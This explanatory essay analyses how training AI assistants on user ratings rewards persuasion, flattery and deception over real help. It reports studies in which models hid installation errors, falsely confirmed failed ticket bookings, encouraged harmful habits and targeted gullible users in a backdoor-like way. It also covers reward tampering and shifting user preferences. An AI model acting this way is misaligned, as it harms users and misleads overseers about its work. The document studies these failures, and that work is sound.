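# User ratings as the reward for an AI assistant: why they favour persuasion over help, and what could replace them

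## How a user's rating becomes a training reward

A personal AI assistant is a computer program that answers people's questions in ordinary language, gives them advice and acts for them through tools such as a calendar or a booking system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. Older assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used components built for narrow tasks, such as sorting each request into a known type. Newer ones run on large language models, which first learn to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing and are then trained further to shape how they respond to people.

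Developers can train an assistant further using user ratings, which are judgments of answers by the people who asked for them. They convert the ratings into a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Over many rounds, the assistant produces more of the answers that people rate well. Users presumably want true benefit, meaning that an answer leaves them better off, by their own informed standards, than they would have been without it. But a rating records only how helpful the answer seemed at the time of rating. Training can therefore raise ratings by making answers more useful or by persuasion, which changes what the user believes or feels about an answer without making it more useful.

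### What assistants collect

Some ratings are explicit, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a star score, or a choice between two answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the figures the company watches when it tests a new model on a small share of ChatGPT's users. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction.

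Other signals are implicit, meaning the user gives them without setting out to judge anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, mentions whether the user keeps the conversation going, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, records whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit. For its coding assistant, Composer, it also tracks whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends an annoyed follow-up.

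Hearts are easy to interpret but rare, at about one per thousand messages. Returning the next day is closer to what a company cares about, but it is hard to trace to any single answer. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When the share of messages that a new user hearted on the first day was ten points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and continued use measures the product's success, not whether users were better off.

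### The training loop

The standard method for turning human judgments into a reward, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is older than today's chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising its current form. Developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, already imagined learning the reward from interaction with the user. But in the following years, chatbot companies mostly paid annotators to judge the outputs.

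With user ratings, the training process becomes a loop that runs through the product. A person asks for something, the assistant answers, and the person reacts or, far more often, doesn't. The company stores the conversation with any reaction.

During training, a model writes huge numbers of trial answers, most of which no user will see, so the developer uses a reward model to predict the rating each one would have earned. Han and colleagues built one using a million examples from Meta's chatbot. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's reply, and a label for whether that reply had received a heart. They over-sampled replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set, then trained a language model to output the probability of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts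 that Meta had seen in live tests.

Some developers skip the reward model and use the label as the reward. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives an example from Cursor's code-completion tool, though the reward in real use is more complicated. In the example, the developer assigns a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Training on these rewards teaches the tool to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

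The model then writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta's version generated four answers per prompt and trained on the best of them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a model trained on reward alone can get worse at things like grammar.

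Finally the company tests the new version and releases it to users, whose reactions feed the next round. The method Jain describes needs new reactions after each update because its mathematics holds only for outputs that the current model produced. In September 2025, Cursor could release a version of its completion tool and gather fresh data within two hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle for Cursor's coding assistant took about five hours, including a check for regressions before each release. By Jain's account, most other providers relied on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model only every few months.

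Ratings are rarely the whole reward. OpenAI says it combines several signals with different weights, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users even when that was unwarranted. OpenAI did not publish its weights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models that learned from annotators, and added predicted hearts with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical versions.

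### Learning from a single thumb

In classic RLHF, an annotator picks one of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the other. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, removes the separate reward model but still needs the pairs. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and nobody knows what the user would have thought of another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that standard RLHF does not directly apply to such data.

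Predicting the label, as Meta did, is one way round the problem. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, is another, and it needs no reward model at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it on prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory people see a result as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. KTO treats an answer with a thumbs-up as something the model should become more likely to write and an answer with a thumbs-down as something it should become less likely to write. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down carry equal weight, the quantity that training tries to shrink for each rated answer is

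$$\text{loss} = 1 - \sigma\big(s\,\beta\,(r - z)\big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $r$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point $z$ measures how far the model has drifted overall, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect levels off. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1.

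With $\beta = 1$ and $z = 0$, $r$ is 0 before training and the loss is 1/2. If the model becomes twice as likely to write an answer that got a thumbs-up, the loss drops to 1/3. Another doubling brings it to 1/5, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before. For a thumbs-down, halving the answer's probability also gives 1/3. If the model makes liked answers more likely through a crude change to its whole behaviour, the reference point $z$ rises too, so the loss barely changes.

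KTO gives liked and disliked examples equal weight by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that weighting the liked examples slightly more usually worked better. Some summaries overstate the role of loss aversion in the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, presents KTO's insight as making a thumbs-down push harder than a thumbs-up, because people feel losses more keenly than gains.

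KTO matched or beat DPO in experiments on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one test it still beat DPO after 90% of the liked examples were removed. Most of the data came from public collections of paired preferences that had been split into single labels, so the results show that a model can learn well from yes-or-no labels, but they are little evidence of what it would learn from the thumbs in a real product. KTO's curve is nearly flat at both ends, so it largely ignores examples that are very hard for the model to fit, which may well be mislabelled. That helps with stray clicks, but it should help much less with a bias that most raters share, because a shared bias makes a consistent pattern that is easy to learn.

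### Users and paid annotators

The company writes guidelines and pays annotators to apply them to other people's prompts. Whom it hires affects the ratings. Casper and colleagues report that about half of one OpenAI workforce were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were aged 25 to 34, and OpenAI had selected annotators for agreement with its own researchers. Companies often pay annotators per example, which encourages them to rush.

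A product can collect user ratings in large numbers at no extra cost. Cursor's completion tool handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Meta received only one heart per thousand messages, but its training set still included 100,000 hearts, which implies roughly 100 million messages.

The user knows what they meant, what they have already tried and whether the tone suited them, all of which an annotator has to guess. But people tend to ask about what they don't know. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is badly placed to judge the reply, whereas an annotator has paid time to look it up. When Han and colleagues read the hearted messages, they found factual answers that users perceived as correct, yet the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

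Unlike an annotator, the user also has a stake in the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan wants to hear that it is good. Users also seldom send a heart when the assistant declines a request, even when it is right to decline, so Meta's heart-predicting model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. Williams and colleagues add that some users reward answers whose harm appears only later, and that a few may deliberately give dishonest ratings to steer the model.

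The model also usually has more information about a user than about an annotator, whose task reveals little about them. It has the user's conversation so far and sometimes stored notes from earlier ones, so it can fit its answer to the person who will rate it. This makes an assistant feel personal, but it also allows an answer to match what that person likes to hear.

Developers still have good reasons to want these ratings. Williams and colleagues give three: the data are free and allow continuous training, satisfied users bring more usage and so more revenue, and ratings from individuals could help developers tailor assistants to each user. Han and colleagues make a more principled argument, that annotators' preferences are a stand-in defined by researchers and an assistant ought to serve the people who use it. This is a fair criticism of relying on annotators, but it doesn't show that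 a user's heart reaction accurately records how well the assistant served them.

### Ratings as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human judgment in this kind of training as an indirect metric for the real target. Training on user ratings relies on a chain of proxies, in which the reward model's score stands for the rating, the rating for the user's satisfaction, and satisfaction for true benefit. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy is useful because it tends to rise and fall with the real target under ordinary conditions, but heavy optimisation finds whatever raises the proxy most easily, including things that don't improve the real target.

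Meta, for example, ran a live test of two versions trained with different weights on hearts, using at least a million prompts for each version. The lighter weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavier weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. The replies became more cheerful, but the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. That score is also a proxy, though it was learned from annotators. People tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts at twice the average rate in the training data. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lighter weight and 2.8% with the heavier one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one exchange, the version trained most heavily on hearts answered a user who was typing gibberish with repeated farewells.

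Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about real users, who have work to finish and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They argue that each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That conclusion is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the reward does capture what users want. This is more plausible in a code editor, where a bad edit may fail to run and the user reacts within the hour. Users can't test advice about a marriage or a pension this way before they rate it. Meta's researchers could spot the farewells because they were silly and easy to count, but a reply that leaves someone wrongly confident can earn the same heart without any telltale phrase.

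## Why persuasion can raise a rating more than help does

Users rate an answer from what they believe about it when the conversation ends, and the assistant has just spent that conversation shaping what they believe. Suppose someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage. They can't rate how much money the advice will save them, because they don't know yet. They rate how much they think it will save, and how the exchange left them feeling probably counts too. As a formula,

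$$\text{rating} = b + e + m$$

Here $b$ is the true benefit, $e$ is the error in the user's belief about that benefit, and $m$ is the effect of their mood. The error is positive when the user thinks the answer helped more than it did. Suppose one reply has a true benefit of 3 points, the user judges that benefit correctly, and their enjoyment of the reply adds 1 point. Another reply has a true benefit of 1 point, but the user believes the benefit is 3 and enjoys the reply just as much. Both replies are rated 4. The training algorithm receives only the total, so a point from false belief or mood raises the reward as much as a point of true benefit. People don't rate by adding up these terms, but the argument holds as long as the rating rises whenever one of them does.

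Persuasion here means anything that raises $e$ or $m$ without changing $b$. Some persuasion is harmless. If a user doubts good advice, the error $e$ is negative, and an assistant that explains its reasons brings it back towards zero. But the reward keeps rising after the error passes zero. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) makes the related point that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, since people can support a case with selectively chosen facts.

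Training on user ratings can make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. The training algorithm makes well-rated answers more likely, whatever earned the rating. If confident answers get better ratings than hedged ones, the model learns to write confidently, whether or not it has anything like a plan to deceive. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback would tend to create systems that tell people what they want to hear and lock in their misconceptions, even if nobody was trying to build a persuasive system.

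### Early versions of the worry

Ought, a research organisation, framed this argument as a problem of hiring experts in a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. In its example, someone is deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery, and the experts who could advise them, human or machine, aim only to get a high score for their answers. One expert recommends against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The asker has to reward one of them and has no good way to choose. Outcomes may take years to appear and can be hard to interpret even then. The asker also can't check the experts' full reasoning, because people consult experts who know more than they do.

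Ought contrasted closed tasks with open-ended ones. Convincing someone to buy a book is closed, because anyone can see whether the person bought it. Finding a book that will help that person is open-ended, and much of the work is deciding what would count as help. Users mostly bring assistants open-ended tasks, but rewarding an assistant for thumbs-up ratings replaces them with the closed task of getting the user to press a button.

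In the same year Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the user as part of the machinery that produces the reward. They distinguish the reward an agent receives from the reward its designers intended:

$$\text{received: } R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{intended: } R(S_t;\,\Theta_*)$$

The reward function has settings $\Theta_t$ at time $t$, and the designers wanted the settings $\Theta_*$. Human feedback updates $\Theta_t$ and should bring it closer to $\Theta_*$. But if the agent's actions can affect the feedback, they can also affect the settings. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering, and a later survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), describes it as influencing the users who train a learned reward model.

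The paper's example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct it if the agent comes by. The agent can also step on squares that change the reward settings, and it scores highest by making both rocks and diamonds count, then collecting everything. Under the paper's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Changing the settings meets both conditions.

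Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from ordinary gaming, in which the agent collects undeserved reward without changing the process that produces it. An assistant that misleads its rater does change that process, because the rating is used to train the reward model. Their mathematics also assumes that the agent learns in the same world where the reward comes from, which is closer to the product loop than to training on a fixed set of annotators' labels. They thought most agents of the time weren't capable of serious tampering. They mention social media algorithms as a possible exception, since Stuart Russell had suggested that these influence users' emotions to generate more likes.

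### Choosing the best-rated of a hundred answers

Persuasion can raise a rating, but whether it crowds out help, and how much, depends on how widely answers vary in each. Let an answer's rating be $q + p$, where $q$ is its quality and $p$ is its persuasiveness, which combines belief error and mood. Suppose that across possible answers to one question, both are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for persuasiveness. The assistant writes 100 answers and the developer trains it on the one with the highest rating, much as Meta trained on the best of four.

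The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the winner is therefore 2.51 times the covariance of quality with the rating, divided by the rating's standard deviation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and persuasiveness, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = 2.51 \times \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_p}}$$

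| Correlation of $q$ and $p$ | Quality of the winner | Persuasiveness of the winner | Rating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 2.03 | 4.79 | 6.82 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 5.61 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| −0.6 | −0.31 | 4.35 | 4.04 |

If quality and persuasiveness are independent, the winning answer is above average by about 1.1 in quality and about 4.5 in persuasiveness. If the developer could select on quality directly, the gain in quality would be 2.5. The two contribute to the rating's gain in proportion to their variances, which here are 1 and 4, so persuasiveness accounts for four-fifths of it. If they varied equally, each would account for half. The user is still better off than with a random answer, but thinks they have gained five times as much as they have.

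With a correlation of −0.6, the winner is worse than an average answer, by about 0.3, while its rating is still 4 points above average. The bottom of the fraction is always positive, so the sign depends on the top, and selection does harm when

$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p}$$

In the example, the threshold is −0.5. If persuasiveness varies no more than quality does, the threshold is −1 or below, and selecting by rating can't lower quality on average, however negatively the two are correlated. The number of answers doesn't affect the threshold, but it scales the effect on quality. At a correlation of −0.6, choosing from 10 answers lowers quality by about 0.2 and choosing from 1,000 lowers it by about 0.4, so a developer who finds that ratings are making the model worse can't fix the problem by optimising harder.

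Persuasiveness and helpfulness should often be positively correlated, since a clear explanation makes an answer both more useful and more convincing. The correlation turns negative where the truth is unwelcome or uncertain. The most useful reply to a bad business plan is one its owner doesn't want to read, and an honest "it depends" sounds less expert than a firm recommendation. Such cases may well be a minority. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a large-scale analysis of conversations with AI, describes assistants' influence in personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases, with a risk of distortion for some users. But an average over all requests can look good even while training makes answers worse on the questions where people need frankness.

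### What the user doesn't see

Sometimes the belief error comes from missing information. An assistant that books a trip or edits files does much of its work out of sight, and the user rates the part that appears on screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training does under this partial observability. In the main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software, and the human rater sees only a log. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can either let the error appear in the log or add a standard instruction that discards error messages. If the log shows nothing about the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried it or tried, failed and hid the error.

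Suppose a visible failure scores −5, a hidden one scores −10 because it is harder to fix later, and no attempt scores 0. A rater who sees a log with no error message and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 30% scores it at −3, higher than the −5 for a visible failure. With these numbers, hiding errors earns a higher rating whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated a version of the example, the trained behaviour switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

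Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can turn on detailed logging that the user would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that no message means the assistant skipped the installation, training favours detailed logging. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

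They name the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification and prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training on partial observations goes wrong. The reasoning is short. Write $J$ for the average true value of what an assistant does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average value as the rater estimates it. If $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate, then

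$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Training optimises for $J_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good behaviour looks to the rater, rather than its true value, $J$. Suppose training settles on behaviour that has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best available behaviour. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is then larger than it would be for the best behaviour. Either the rater overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates less but at the expense of $J$, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it covers DPO as well as training with a separate reward model.

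The theory assumes a better rater than real ones, who weighs the possibilities sensibly and chooses with only a little noise. The gap closes completely only if the rater also knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, which no user does. Lang and colleagues also tried including the rater's beliefs in the training algorithm. In three of four toy cases where ordinary training failed, this produced the best behaviour. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings could reveal that the user minded.

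A user may see all of the assistant's work and still be unable to judge it, as with the question about the two medicines. People then rely on signs such as fluency, detail and confidence, which a model can produce without the knowledge they usually indicate. The error term grows here too, but showing the user more of the work can reduce it only if the user understands what they see.

Flattery can raise a rating through the mood term alone. Someone who shares a poem may know it is nothing special and still press thumbs-up because the reply was kind. Often the compliment also changes what the user believes, as when it convinces a would-be founder that the plan is sound and the assistant perceptive. A user might also count the pleasure as a benefit, and there is nothing wrong with an assistant that is nice to talk to. The problem arises when the assistant puts warmth ahead of something the user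 needed to hear.

### Changing what the user wants

The discussion so far assumes that the user's standards stay fixed and that the assistant affects only the user's estimate of how well it met them. An assistant could also change the standards, which makes it unclear which ones should define the benefit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this case formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable $\theta$ to the usual states and actions to represent the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which they call the cognitive state. The same event can score differently depending on $\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

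In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he scores that at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further showing at +100. His scores add up to zero after two steps and are positive in total from the third, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about a one-way change in someone's preferences if the change is possible and leads to higher average scores than the person could ever give without it.

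A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is even more dangerous as a reward, because only the changed Bob gives the rating. The total never includes the −100, so changing him becomes worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF close to this arrangement, since people judge a reply after reading it. They argue that, without special measures, training may lead a model to win the rater over by any means available, including flattery, sounding authoritative and hiding information.

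The scores alone don't determine whether a change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where Bob hates exercise until an assistant gets him into the habit. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive selves should do the scoring. Using Bob's original preferences protects him from conversion, but it also stops anyone from growing out of a bad idea. The most cautious option allows a change only if no self the person could become would judge that it left things worse, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. All eight either encourage some unwanted influence or rule out too much.

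In the formula, then, $b$ has a definite value only once someone has decided whose standards count. The phrase "by their own informed standards" narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it, because people can become informed in different ways and end up wanting different things.

### How persuasive the models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the size of the persuasion term. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model instructed to persuade by giving information.

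Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved people by about 13 points, ordinary online workers by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters moved people less than the AI did even though they had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour practice sessions against the AI, returning debaters reached 9.7. In a fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by about 7p.

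The advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. An AI model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than they did. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. These ratings are the study's closest equivalents to a user rating. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). These last two findings are correlations, but they suggest that an assistant could raise its ratings by making more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

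This is evidence about what models can do when someone tells them to persuade. It doesn't show that training on ratings brings the ability out, a question Williams and colleagues studied with simulated users. It also doesn't give the ratio of spreads that the harm condition needs, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy but not how much each conversation benefited anyone. In 2021 Barnes had good reasons to doubt that strong persuasion would be easy. Political campaigns seemed to change few minds, and evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. The newer results weaken that doubt for a single conversation, though less so for lasting change. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four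 and a half months. Because the effects fade, users who rate a chat as it ends do so when persuasion is near its peak.

### When users find out

Users who resent being misled may give an assistant lower ratings for it, but whether this removes the advantage of misleading them depends on when they find out.

If they find out before they rate, the punishment goes straight into the reward. Suppose a trick adds $g$ points to the rating when the user doesn't notice it and costs $l$ points when they do, and that a share $d$ of users notice. The trick pays on average when

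$$(1-d)\,g > d\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If a trick lowers the rating three times as much when noticed as it raises it when unnoticed, training drops the trick only once a quarter of users notice. Training therefore removes clumsy tricks, such as praising gibberish, and keeps the ones that few people spot. General suspicion helps less than spotting a particular trick. A user who has learned that assistants flatter everyone may take two points off every answer, but this leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and the most flattering one can still win. Suspicion changes the order only if users can tell which answers to mark down.

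Users often discover that an answer was wrong after they have rated it. The traveller gives a thumbs-up to a confident claim about visa rules and learns the truth at the airport. By then the thumbs-up is in the training data. Any complaint attaches to a later conversation, and it can correct the earlier rating only if the developer links the two. Carroll and colleagues show the same problem with clickbait, which wins a click but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon isn't a safe fix by itself, because it also gives a system time to influence people in slower ways and be rewarded for it, as happens with Bob.

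In many cases the user never finds out that the assistant's help was bad. Someone who turns down a job on its advice doesn't see how taking the job would have turned out. A hidden error in an installation may surface months later as a fault that nobody connects to it. And if the assistant has changed what the user wants, the user may no longer see anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to keep her eating healthily. It learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep up good habits. In the end she is content with her fast food and would give the assistant a good rating however long she waited to rate it.

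Users' vigilance may even help an assistant mislead them where they can't check. In one of Barnes's scenarios, an assistant is reliably right about daily matters where people know the answer, and so earns their trust on questions where they don't. Training on ratings would produce this pattern. Users discover a wrong train time within the hour and rate it down, while accurate train times make them readier to believe what the same assistant tells them about a pension.

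## What models learned when trained on ratings in experiments

In 2024 Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to game its users if its reward came from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had a second language model play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. People rate replies only occasionally, and language models turned out to be very bad at imitating this, so the researchers ranked the conversations by rating and counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model with KTO, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

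The model could find better-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote, and the best-rated replies often went against its safety training. Williams and colleagues therefore did not assume that harmful behaviour would appear, but it did so within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

### Four kinds of conversation

In the first setting, a simulated user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and makes clear that they want to give in. The user rates replies highly if they support this. The model learned to encourage users to give in, sometimes with practical tips. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about taking medicines from work, selling them, and replacing them once she won. The trained model described this as a loan and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

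In the second setting, people ask about political topics in a way that hints at their own views, which range from socialist to alt-right. The original model tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed strongly, even with extreme positions.

In the third setting, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling or neglecting their medication. Another model estimates from the conversation how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. A user who goes ahead has a good experience, reports back, and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant can therefore get higher ratings by getting people to act. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went on to do the risky thing. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to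 turn out well so reliably.

### From a failed booking to a false confirmation

The fourth setting is a booking assistant. A user wants to surprise their parents with tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant asks for the date, the theatre and the number of tickets, and the user supplies them. The assistant then searches the ticket system, which returns a database error. The user can't see the search or the error.

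Another AI model wrote the earlier conversation, and the model in training has to write the next message. Its instructions forbid it to give ticket details unless a search has succeeded. They also mention that the user won't know about the error unless the assistant brings it up. The simulated user, who is instructed to dislike errors, then rates the message. Admitting the error tends to earn a low rating, while a false confirmation earns a high one because the user can't tell that it is false.

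If a few messages in a batch happen to gloss over the error, they are likely to rank in the top sixteenth, and KTO makes messages like them more common in the next batch. By the end of training, the model was telling users that their bookings had gone through. It also learned two less blatant tactics. Sometimes it carried on as if the search had never happened and asked for more details. At other times it questioned the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

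This is much like the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues analysed. No user can see the search, so this can happen even to users who aren't gullible.

### Finding the users who can be gamed

The therapy setting is harder to defend, because many people would give a better rating to a chatbot that helped them resist a bad habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran it again with some simulated users who were gameable, meaning that an assistant could use harmful means to get positive feedback from them, and others who were not. In the overspending conversations, for example, the gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, and the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

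The assistant also received stored notes suggesting that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The earlier condition for when a trick pays also shows why telling users apart matters so much. If the model's information implies a probability $p$ that this user is gameable, a harmful reply that gains $g$ points with gameable users and loses $l$ with others pays on average when

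$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

If $p$ is 2% for every user, bad behaviour raises the expected reward only when the gain is more than 49 times the loss, so a model that treated all users alike would learn to behave well. But if the notes reliably identify gameable users, $p$ is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for everyone else, and the model gets the most reward by behaving badly only with gameable users. When the gain and loss are equal, behaving badly with users who show a clue raises the expected reward if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

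The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. In another variant there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out from the rest of the conversation which users were gameable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. A model that recognises gameable users imperfectly can therefore still target them, but it also harms some other users.

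Averages across all users hardly show this. If the assistant harms every gameable user and nobody else, its overall rate of harm is 2%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. A standard test whose questions don't include the clue may never trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on, except that no attacker planted it. They asked a trained model about trying methamphetamine. With no notes on the user, it advised firmly against it. When they added two lines describing a person who depended on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

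### Safety data and vetoes

To keep teaching the model good behaviour during training, Williams and colleagues mixed in public collections of human judgments about helpful and safe answers. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when these judgments made up as much as 75% of the training set.

They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to veto harmful conversations before training. In one version, they asked it whether the assistant's replies were harmful. In another, they gave it a long list of principles. In a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5, and they removed anything above 2. A further version kept the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case.

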